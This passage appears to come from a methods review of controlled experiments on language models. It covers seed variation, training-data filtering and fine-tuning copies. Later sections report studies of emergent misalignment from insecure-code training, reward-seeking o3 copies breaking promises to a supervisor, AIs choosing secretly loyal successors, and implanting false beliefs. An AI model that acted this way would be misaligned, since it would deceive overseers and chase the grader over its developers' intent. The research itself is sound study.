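van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten such models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Within each size, average scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly similar, and the main phases of learning came at about the same points in training. The models' individual answers were less alike. On two sets of science questions, the agreement between models with different seeds was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1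 is perfect. With four equally common answers, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%

agreement. Two models with almost the same score could thus give different answers to more than a third of the questions. Some of this probably comes from guessing, since models this small can't answer many of the questions. Still, it suggests that a model's average score is a better guide to what retraining would produce than its answer to any particular question.

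Two of the 50 models were clear outliers, and both were among the ten largest. Their prediction errors jumped during training and their test scores dropped suddenly. A researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier, and might have blamed its poor results on the size or the training text. Gender bias scores also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences between the models.

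Chance also matters in later training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a 1,000-question test to compare recipes for giving a model further training. It then repeated one recipe, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the test's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points, and some of the reported differences between recipes were too small to distinguish from this variation.

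These results may not carry over to the largest models. Several of the experiments described earlier used Qwen3-235B, which has more than 500 times as many weights as the largest model in *PolyPythias*. Training a model of that size ten times to see how much the results vary would be extremely expensive. Researchers who alter a model's training text to study the text's effects face the same problem on a smaller scale, because they need to train the model with several seeds on each version of the text.

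### Inbred mice and clonal fish

Biologists have long worked with inbred strains of mice. The mice in a strain are almost genetically identical, so a difference between two strains ought to be the same wherever someone measures it. In *Genetics of mouse behavior*, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) tested this by running the same six behavioural tests in three laboratories at the same time. The tests included exploring an open space, balancing on a rotating rod and choosing between alcohol and water. The team used the same kinds of apparatus and the same procedures in each laboratory, and matched many other features of the surroundings.

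The strains differed markedly in every test. In some tests the laboratories did too, and the size of some strain differences depended on the laboratory. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that in a raised maze, the combination of strain and laboratory accounted for roughly 21% of the variation in how often mice entered the arms, after setting aside the other factors. A later study, *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, found that the direction of a difference could also change. In another raised maze, one strain stretched forward cautiously more often than a second strain in Giessen and less often in Munich, while three other laboratories found no difference. For most measures, though, the laboratory affected only the size of the difference.

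For a model, the equivalent of the laboratory is everything around the weights, including hidden instructions, sampler settings and the program that scores the answers. The mouse experiments suggest that even a precisely measured difference between two models may shrink or reverse in another set-up, and more runs in the original set-up won't reveal this.

Researchers who have the weights are better placed to find out why their results differ. Two teams can exchange files and swap one component at a time until the difference disappears. In the later *Plenary Lecture* (National Research Council, 2004), Crabbe concedes that mouse behaviour often depends on some detail of the environment that nobody can identify.

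Raising genetically identical animals in matching surroundings does not make them behave identically either. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) moved newborn mollies into separate, highly standardised tanks. The fish developed substantial individual differences, though the researchers had expected them to behave much the same, and giving other mollies more social contact did not change how much they varied. In *Born This Way*, researchers recorded 107 clones for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days and traced the start of these differences to before birth.

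Models trained with different seeds are the closest parallel to these fish, since the same text and procedure still produce models that give different answers. Copies of a finished model all share the effects of chance during its training. A biologist needs many cloned fish in each group because treated and untreated fish may have differed since birth, but an experimenter comparing two copies of a model doesn't have to allow for such differences. However, a group of cloned fish also shows how much individuals with the same genes vary, while a thousand copies of one model don't show how it would have turned out with another seed.

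## Raising models on altered training data

In *controlled rearing*, researchers remove or change one kind of text in a model's training data and train from scratch, keeping the model's design and training procedure fixed. They then compare the result with models trained on the original text to see what that kind of text contributed. Retraining with a new random seed shows how much the result depends on chance.

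Biologists rear animals in altered surroundings for the same reason. Young songbirds that never hear an adult sing grow up with abnormal songs, so they must learn part of the song from others. But a bird raised in isolation also misses everything else that other birds provide. Herodotus tells of a pharaoh who had a shepherd raise two babies without speaking to them, to find out which language they would speak. Such an experiment is cruel, and it would reveal very little about how children learn any particular piece of grammar. A milder experiment would keep a child from ever hearing a certain verb in the passive, but Leong and Linzen (2024) point out in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* that this would be hard to ensure. Psychologists can teach people invented languages instead, but these often have fewer than 50 words.

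Researchers can train a model on language in an order that no child could experience. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained models on conversations with children in order of the children's age, in reverse order and in random order. The models scored 75.6%, 77.6% and 76.9% respectively on a grammar test. These differences were about as large as those between training runs with different random seeds, so putting simpler speech first gave no clear advantage.

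### A rare phrase

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days". These are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the number normally comes before the adjective. English speakers accept them anyway, but reject "a blue five pencils". Some linguists think people can use such rare patterns because they are born with knowledge of grammar. Misra and Mahowald tested whether a language model could learn the pattern from more common ones.

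Misra and Mahowald used BabyLM, a 100-million-word collection of transcribed speech, children's books and other text, meant to approximate what a child might encounter by the age of ten. A search program found 2,448 of the phrases in 11.5 million utterances, or about 0.02%. They removed these phrases, repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same, and trained models on each version of the corpus with three random seeds.

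The test had 2,027 items that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not appear in the training text. Each came with four faulty versions, which for our example would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score for each version was

score = (1 / length) × ln[p(phrase, given the words before it) / p(phrase, from word frequencies alone)]

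Dividing by the word frequencies stops a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. A model passed an item only if the correct phrase outscored all four faulty ones.

Models that had seen the phrases in training passed about 70% of the items, and models that had seen none passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time, still well below 47%. Simple statistical models that predict each word from the one or three words before it passed none of the items.

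In another version of the corpus, scrambled phrases like "five beautiful a days" replaced the real ones. Models trained on this corpus scored only 37% on the scrambled pattern, although it appeared there many times. Other models trained without the real pattern scored higher on it, so something in the rest of English must help models learn it.

To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed related sentences as well. Removing phrases with "the", such as "the usual forty dollars fine", made almost no difference. Removing phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. In the original corpus, adjectives follow "a" and "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. Scores also fell sharply when the researchers removed enough sentences to make the two equally common. This drop may have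 little to do with grammar, since the change affected the simple word-sequence models too.

Loss of text does not explain these results. A control corpus lost as much text as the largest of these removals, but the text was chosen at random and included none of the related phrases. Models trained on this corpus gave the unseen phrases higher scores than the models trained after these removals did.

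### What the filter leaves behind

All this depends on how many of the phrases the search program missed. In the last check by hand, it found 17 out of 18. With so small a sample, it could still be missing 27% of them, which would leave about 900 in the corpus, whereas Misra and Mahowald allowed for 300. They added 300 scrambled phrases and found that these hardly changed the models' scores, so 300 leftover real phrases should not matter much either. But they also argue that the rest of English makes the real pattern easier to learn, so a model might learn more from 300 real examples than from 300 scrambled ones.

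*Under the Influence* (2026) raises the same doubt about filtering studies in general. It cites an experiment that inserted invented words into the training text instead of removing anything. The models learned how a word behaves when a sentence showed it directly, but failed to infer it from indirect evidence. Invented words may be harder because a model has seen them nowhere else, while "beautiful", "five" and "days" are familiar. The results could also disagree because filters left some direct evidence behind.

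*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) filters broadly, wrongly removing some sentences in order to miss as few examples of the target pattern as possible. This still removes only 0.22% of the corpus for one grammatical pattern and 0.067% for another. The researchers then read a random sample of what remained.

Another approach is to look for the indirect evidence itself. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) estimates mathematically how much each training sentence influenced a model's grammatical judgements. It compares removing the 60,000 most influential sentences that contain no direct example, about 2.5% of the corpus, with removing other sets of 60,000. One set matches the influential sentences in length and word frequency, and another shares vocabulary with the test questions. Removing a construction often also removes long sentences or particular words,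 and these comparisons can separate such side effects from the effect of the grammar.

### Why nobody says "one hour was lasted by the meeting"

Most English verbs that take an object have a passive, but a few, such as "last" and "cost", do not. Children can't learn these exceptions just from never hearing "was lasted by", because they probably never hear "was defenestrated by" either, which English speakers accept. Leong and Linzen tested two explanations. Under *entrenchment*, learners who often hear a verb in the active and never in the passive conclude that the passive is wrong. Under *affectedness*, a verb can be passive if its action changes its object. Dropping a cup affects the cup, but a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't affect the hour. In ordinary English, verbs that don't affect their objects are also rarely passive, so researchers can't separate the two explanations by observing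 speakers.

Leong and Linzen first measured the *passive drop*, the fall in a sentence's rating when it changes from active to passive. On a 100-point scale, English speakers' ratings fell by an average of 62 points for verbs like "last" and 9 for verbs like "hit". For models, the drop is the difference between the log-probabilities of the active and passive sentences. Models trained on 100 million words of web text ranked the verbs similarly to the English speakers, with a correlation of about 0.9.

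To test entrenchment, the researchers altered the training corpus to make "drop" as rare in the passive as "last". The original corpus had 3,279 active and 1,146 passive uses of "drop", and the altered one had 3,253 and 18. They did the same for other pairs of verbs, with five seeds for each corpus. The altered verbs' passive drop always rose, by 2 to 4 points in log probability, but usually stayed well below that of the verb each was meant to match. The passive drop of unaltered verbs did not change significantly.

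To test affectedness, they replaced "drop" with "last" in active sentences, which produced sentences about a pilot who "lasted" a bomb into the water. The same treatment made "cost" and "resemble" more acceptable in the passive, but had no consistent effect on "last". One reason may be that the edits changed at most 9% of the uses of "last", because it mostly appears without an object.

A last experiment added an invented verb, always in the active, to up to 2,000 sentences. The more often the verb appeared, the less acceptable its passive became, as entrenchment predicts. Leong and Linzen also report support for affectedness, but that hypothesis predicts a smaller drop when the verb appears in sentences whose object is strongly affected, such as "The thief robbed the jewelry store", and they found a larger one. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and could have come from the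 test material, because models that had learned the verb in such sentences were also tested on such sentences, while the others were tested on different ones. The evidence from these models is therefore good for entrenchment and mixed for affectedness.

Entrenchment may combine two kinds of evidence. A learner who hears "Lucy donated the car to Divya" has heard an alternative to "Lucy donated Divya the car", while "Lucy donated generously" only shows that the verb is common. Linguists call the first kind *preemption*. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) uses controlled rearing to separate the two, which Leong and Linzen did not attempt.

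### The effect of a single document

The same comparison can measure how much a model owes to one piece of text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced a measure that *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates as

mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)], over training sets S that include x − E[L(A(S′), x)], over training sets S′ that do not

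Here x is the document, A is the training procedure, A(S) is the model it produces from the text S, and L is how accurately that model predicts x. E is the average over random choices of training text and randomness in training.

Suppose models predict 60% of the words in an encyclopedia entry on Paris if they trained on it and 58% if they did not. The difference is 2 points because many other documents contain the same information. For a list of a club's members, the figures might be 60% and 15%, and the 45-point difference would show that the models trained on the list had memorised it.

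A single pair of models would not be enough to measure this. If accuracy on a document varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of 14 points. With 200 models on each side, the standard error falls to 1 point. Researchers can use the same models for every document. If each model trains on a random half of the corpus, any given document will be in about half of the training sets, so researchers only have to regroup the models by whether they trained on that document.

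The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the original experiments used 400 models. The most strongly memorised texts tended to be unusual ones, such as tables, bulleted lists and passages in capitals. The original paper warns that its models and corpora were orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones.

### Leaving out dangerous biology

Filtering can also keep a model from learning things its makers do not want it to know. Companies usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but this tends to suppress knowledge without removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead removed text related to biological weapons before training in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens.

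The stronger filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect words, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Models in the filtered condition were trained on slightly more than one pass of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same.

On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Performance outside biology did not noticeably decline.

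The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still cites this result as evidence for keeping dangerous material out of training. But the filtered models could still understand the facts they lacked, and could use a passage containing the answer when it was in the context.

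The experiment doesn't show which documents mattered. A filter that acts on two suspect words also removes a lot of ordinary virology, and a model trained on less virology will do worse on questions about dangerous viruses even if its training data never included a weapons manual. This may not matter to someone who wants a safer model, but a narrower removal, such as the filtering of individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), would better show what the dangerous passages themselves contribute.

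### Stories about AI

Training text also contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, and much of it describes systems that turn on their makers. Some researchers worry that models learn from this how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model. One, from the *Deep Ignorance* project, trained on ordinary text. Another trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The last two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the AI choosing the harmful action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's.

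In the test, each model played an AI assistant choosing between two options, such as building a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one secretly loyal to the assistant's own. One set of questions used scenarios like those in the invented documents, and a second set used scenarios the documents did not cover.

| Training text | Harmful choices, matching documents | Harmful choices, no matching documents |
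|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The cleanest comparison is between the last two rows. Both models were trained on about the same amount of invented text about the same scenarios, and they differed mainly in what the AI in the documents chose to do. Memorised answers can't easily explain the 34-point gap on questions without matching documents. The filtered model's results are harder to interpret because the filter flagged 9.3% of the main training text, which was replaced with repeated text.

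Each row represents one training run. The paper's error bars come from eight versions of the prompt, so they do not cover variation between seeds, which Tice and colleagues could not afford to measure. They cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, though the ten-seed experiments described earlier produced outliers. It would be surprising if chance produced a 34-point gap, but chance could easily explain the rise from 45% to 51%, which disappears on the second set of questions.

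After later training in conversation, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model raised on good examples still made harmful choices only 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. But the model raised on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. The experiment therefore gives fairly strong evidence that good examples help, but much weaker evidence that bad ones do lasting harm. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

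Each run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. At $2 an hour, a run would cost $40,000, and measuring counterfactual memorization with 400 such models would cost $16 million. Repeating only the end of training would be cheaper. Adding the good examples in roughly the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit, so a laboratory could train one model up to that point and finish it several times with different seeds. This would miss any variation that arises earlier.

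### Models that have never heard of the Second World War

Some researchers select training text by date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Willison (2026) reports that its corpus contains 260 billion tokens of English. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models of Polish from before 1918 and lists several model families with varying cutoff dates, including one with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

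These models allow a fair test of prediction. A modern model that "predicts" the moon landing has probably read about it. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, Levine and colleagues report how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to a model with the 1931 cutoff, as measured by the probabilities it gave them. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

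The cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on the documents. A model can learn how a war ended from a modern preface to an old book, which is the same problem as the missed phrases. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues check for such leaks with a test of 2,344 historical events. Teaching the model to hold a conversation can also leak modern knowledge if the example answers come from a modern model. The examples for talkie came from old reference works, and the answers for TypewriterLM were restricted to vocabulary from historical sources.

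Comparing talkie with a modern model would be a poor controlled experiment. The modern model's training data includes text about computers, but it is also far larger and differs in style and subject matter. Two models from the same family with neighbouring training cutoffs differ much less, so comparing them would better show what the intervening years of text contributed.

### From a small model to a large one, or to a child

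A result from controlled rearing may not carry over to other kinds of model, because the best training text for one design can be a poor choice for another. Feng and colleagues trained two designs of similar size on the same five collections of text. The BabyLM mixture gave GPT-2, which predicts the next word, its best grammar score, 82.9%. The same mixture gave RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, only 59.4%, while invented conversations with children gave it 78.5%.

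Size can matter as much. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the best way to filter out low-quality text depends on the model's size, and that sometimes it is best not to filter at all. Text that harms a small model might therefore help a large one. Grammar experiments have begun to get larger. *Under the Influence* filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens, but this is still about a hundredth of the text in *Deep Ignorance*, whose models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

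Small models are preferable for claims about children because they train on a more realistic amount of text. Estimates of how many words children encounter differ widely: Leong and Linzen cite 2 to 7 million a year, while Trott's estimate is about 1 million. Even when a corpus is a realistic size, repeated training on it can make the exposure unrealistic. Misra and Mahowald's models went through their corpus up to 20 times, for a total of up to 2 billion words.

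Models and children also differ in the kind of experience they get. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found in *BabyLM's First Constructions* that models trained on child-sized amounts of text learned many constructions, including some difficult ones. The researchers acknowledge that the training text matched a child's experience only in amount. Children see what people are talking about, want things, and hear adults rephrase their mistakes.

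Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that, because of such differences, we can learn more about children from a model's successes than from its failures. If a model learns a pattern from text alone, a child who can also see and interact should be able to learn it too, but a child may also succeed where the model fails by using something the model lacks. This seems right about what is possible. The models that accepted "a beautiful five days" without having seen such a phrase are evidence against the claim that nobody could learn it without inborn grammar, but children might still learn it in some other way. Leong and Linzen make a similar point about their own results. Models learn by tracking which words occur together, so frequency unsurprisingly affected them more than meaning did, but the reverse could be true for children.

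Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, propose using models much as biologists use animals, to decide which experiments are worth doing on people. They gave models trained on speech to children a single sentence with an invented verb, such as "She pilked the ball to mommy", and measured how readily the models accepted the verb in the other order, as in "She pilked mommy the ball". They tested every combination of the features they were studying in the first sentence, which took far more experiments than any laboratory could run with toddlers. The results suggested that how readily children extend a new verb to the other order depends on whether the order of the nouns in the first sentence matches their prominence in the conversation. Misra and Kim have designed experiments to test this on children.

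## Giving identical copies different experiences

An experimenter can give identical copies of one finished model short periods of further training that differ in one feature, and then test them all in the same way. This is cheaper than training new models from scratch on altered text, and it avoids the chance differences that new models start with.

The simplest comparison is with a copy that gets no further training. As Schulz and Scheuber point out, this untreated copy can show that the training changed the model, but not which part of the training did it. Suppose a model trained on rude customer-service emails starts insulting people who ask about geography, while an untreated copy stays polite. The rudeness of the emails may be the cause, but the trained copy has also had thousands of extra updates and read many emails. To test whether the rudeness is responsible, the experimenter needs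 another copy trained on the same emails with polite replies.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes, without warning the user. The copies then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model for programming.

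Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control copy:

| Copy | Requests in training | Answers in training | Broad bad behaviour on the usual test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary programming requests | Code with security holes | Yes |
| Secure | The same requests | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same code with security holes | No |

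The secure copies show that neither further training itself nor practice at answering these requests with code accounts for the effect. The educational copies trained on the same answers as the insecure ones, so writing faulty code is not enough to cause it. Whether the user asked for faulty code also matters. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request explains the answers without any malice on the assistant's part, but the comparison does not test this explanation.

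Dubiński and colleagues later found that educational copies were less harmless than they had seemed. They trained seven educational and seven secure copies of GPT-4.1, each with a different random seed. Both kinds gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then added text to each question saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the answer was for legitimate purposes only. With this text, the educational copies gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, including the view that women belong in the kitchen. The secure copies still gave almost none, so the added text alone did not cause the misaligned answers. Educational copies of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the added text.

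In GPT-4.1, then, the teaching requests had confined the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the training data. The control removed the user's ignorance of the security holes, but it also added a distinctive kind of request that the model could associate with the behaviour.

### Effects tied to the format of the training data

The form of the training examples can matter as much as their content. Dubiński and colleagues also trained copies of GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. These copies gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when instructed to write the answer as a Python string.

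In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of several training sets but kept the content. For example, they turned a chatbot's statement that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos into a short program that returns the same sentence. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Misalignment fell whether they turned conversation into code or code into advice, so the rewriting itself may have weakened some of the examples.

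Li and colleagues also used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73, so the copies tended to behave worse on questions closer to their training data. Researchers may therefore miss an effect if they test only distant questions, or overestimate how far it spreads if they test only close ones.

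### General damage and chance

Further training can make a model worse at everything, and a confused model may give dangerous advice without having become more inclined to harm anyone. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore measured ability and coherence alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control copies on the same prompts with harmless answers. They scored each kind of behaviour by how much of the remaining room for deterioration the training had used up:

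shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 70% gives a shift of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The control copies' shifts were close to zero. Among the copies trained on harmful answers, those of Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift, 0.565, but they also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests. Copies of Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much, 5.9 points, but their average shift was only 0.217. Damage to the copies' abilities may explain part of Ministral's shift, but it does not reliably produce one that large.

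The scores leave out incoherent answers. In copies of Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, and the remaining answers may not be typical of what the copies would otherwise have said.

Domingues and colleagues trained each copy once, using the same seed for a harmful copy and its control. They argue that the difference between the two cannot come from randomness in training. Sharing a seed does remove some differences, such as the starting values of the weights that the training adds. But measuring how much the result varies with the seed takes more than one pair, and the variation can be large. In a further experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then changed the instruction to "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked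 the copies for their names. Copies that differed only in their seed ranged from never answering "Hitler" to doing so 90% of the time.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

In the experiments on insecure code, further training is the experience being studied, but it can also be used to test how earlier training changed a model. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intended or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

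Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing what copies of a model had learned about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a single training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. They trained copies on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents treated it as true that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

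| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An untreated copy would have been a misleading control. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the untreated early version, probably because both sets of documents discussed honesty at length. The late copy with the 87% rate behaved much like the untreated late version, as if its documents had no effect. Comparing the two trained copies cancels out the effects of what their documents have in common.

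The documents had to describe two parties because of a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law preferred a certain way of writing lists in code. It concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. With only one party in the documents, a model that serves users might likewise follow the grader because it takes the grader's taste as a sign of theirs. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other and calculated

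gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (rate when the two preferences are swapped)

They applied this to three harmless habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) make six pairs, so testing three habits in two directions required 36 trained copies of each version of o3. Across 14 programming tests, the gaps in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. This makes it unlikely that o3 had simply become more responsive to all parties' preferences.

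Late copies also mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, so part of the growth might come from better recall. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, and the growth remained. But on ten of the tests, at most 1.1% of the early version's answers met this condition, so the check is not very informative. The trend also comes from a single training run. The difference between 87% and 9% is better evidence because it is between two copies of the same version, and a similar difference appeared in a test about falsifying reports.

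### Whether implanted beliefs work like acquired ones

This method assumes that a copy trained on documents treats their claims as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by implanting false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. A copy trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied this when writing software for an oven. Copies with plausible false beliefs usually kept them through four rounds of argument with another model. Less plausible claims held up worse. A copy trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

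Stating the claim in the prompt is easier than training the model on documents, but the resulting belief is weaker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models trained to adopt facts from a prompt gave up those facts more readily when challenged than models trained on documents did. Højmark and colleagues also worried that a model would recognise a strange claim about its grader as a test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model trained on documents may still be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

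Even a firmly implanted belief may differ from one that a model acquires through reward. During its original training, o3 had millions of chances to learn from scores and never needed to read an article about what the grader rewarded. The experiment shows how the late version acts on information about its grader. Inferring that the same disposition guided its behaviour before it saw the documents requires assuming that the documents changed nothing else. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not broadly compare the trained copies with the originals on unrelated prompts.

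They tested the method on copies of GPT-OSS 120B that they had trained to please a known party. On short programming problems, it identified the right party every time. On three other tests, it wrongly suggested that the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

### Rewards that depend on what a copy does

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapted a 1967 experiment in which Seligman and Maier gave pairs of dogs electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. The other, called the *yoked* dog, received shocks of the same number and length, but its panel did nothing. A day later, both could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn. Seligman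 and Maier called this *learned helplessness*.

Church identified a flaw in yoked designs in 1964. Suppose some dogs are more sensitive to shocks and press sooner. A sensitive dog with control gets short shocks, but one yoked to a less sensitive partner gets long ones, because the shocks always fit the reactions of the dog with control. Using more pairs does not help, since the mismatch always falls on the yoked dog. Two copies of a model avoid this bias because they start out identical, and the random draws that later make them differ favour neither.

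In Schulz's first experiment, copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The copies that controlled their rewards later learned a new task faster than their twins. But they had given the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for their twins, so the two groups had also practised different things.

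The second experiment removed this difference, which nobody could do with dogs. In each of 16 pairs, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers in the same order. Every update covered eight games, two of which contained the answer B then A. One copy always received its two rewards for those games, while the other received its two for games chosen without regard to the answers. Both then learned a different task, with three possible answers at each of three steps. The copies whose rewards had followed the answers gained 8.67 percentage points more in their average probability of a correct sequence early in training, and they did better in all 16 pairs. If the rewards made no difference, the chance of either group doing better in all 16 pairs would be 2/2¹⁶, about 1 in 33,000.

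The yoked copies did not become helpless as the dogs did. In the first experiment, Schulz included reference copies that skipped the reward training. The yoked copies learned about as fast as these, while the copies with control learned faster, with an advantage of 3.81 points. The second experiment had no reference copies, so the 8.67-point difference between twins could mean that having control helped one, that lacking it hurt the other, or both.

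"Control" also means less here than it does for a dog, because neither copy in the second experiment chose its answers. The rewards pushed one copy steadily towards an answer it already favoured and the other in random directions. Schulz leaves open whether a steady push is enough to produce the advantage, but one result from the first experiment suggests it might be. Schulz trained further copies, without rewards, to imitate the answers of the copies with control. These imitators beat the reference copies by 3.35 points, nearly as much as the copies with control did.

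### What else carries over from training

When the outcome is the speed of learning, two copies can differ because of the training software's leftover records. Most language models train with an optimizer called Adam, which keeps running averages based on each weight's recent gradients (a gradient measures how fast the error would rise if the weight increased). Leaving out some corrections,

change in a weight = −learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

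Suppose earlier training left one copy with an average squared gradient of 100 for a particular weight and the other copy with 1. Given the same average gradient, the first copy's weight would initially change a tenth as much as the second's. The first copy would seem slow to learn even if its weights were not the cause. Schulz therefore cleared these records in every copy before the new task.

Copies can also have a similar difference in their weights that their answers do not show. A tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. In simple gradient descent, however, one small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. Two copies can therefore give identical answers but learn at very different speeds, for a reason that has little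 to do with what they experienced. Schulz rescaled the trained layers of every copy to a common standard, which left their answers unchanged. Researchers who train copies through a company's service, as Dubiński and colleagues did with OpenAI's models, do not have the weights and cannot make this correction.

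## Which classic confounds disappear and which return in another form

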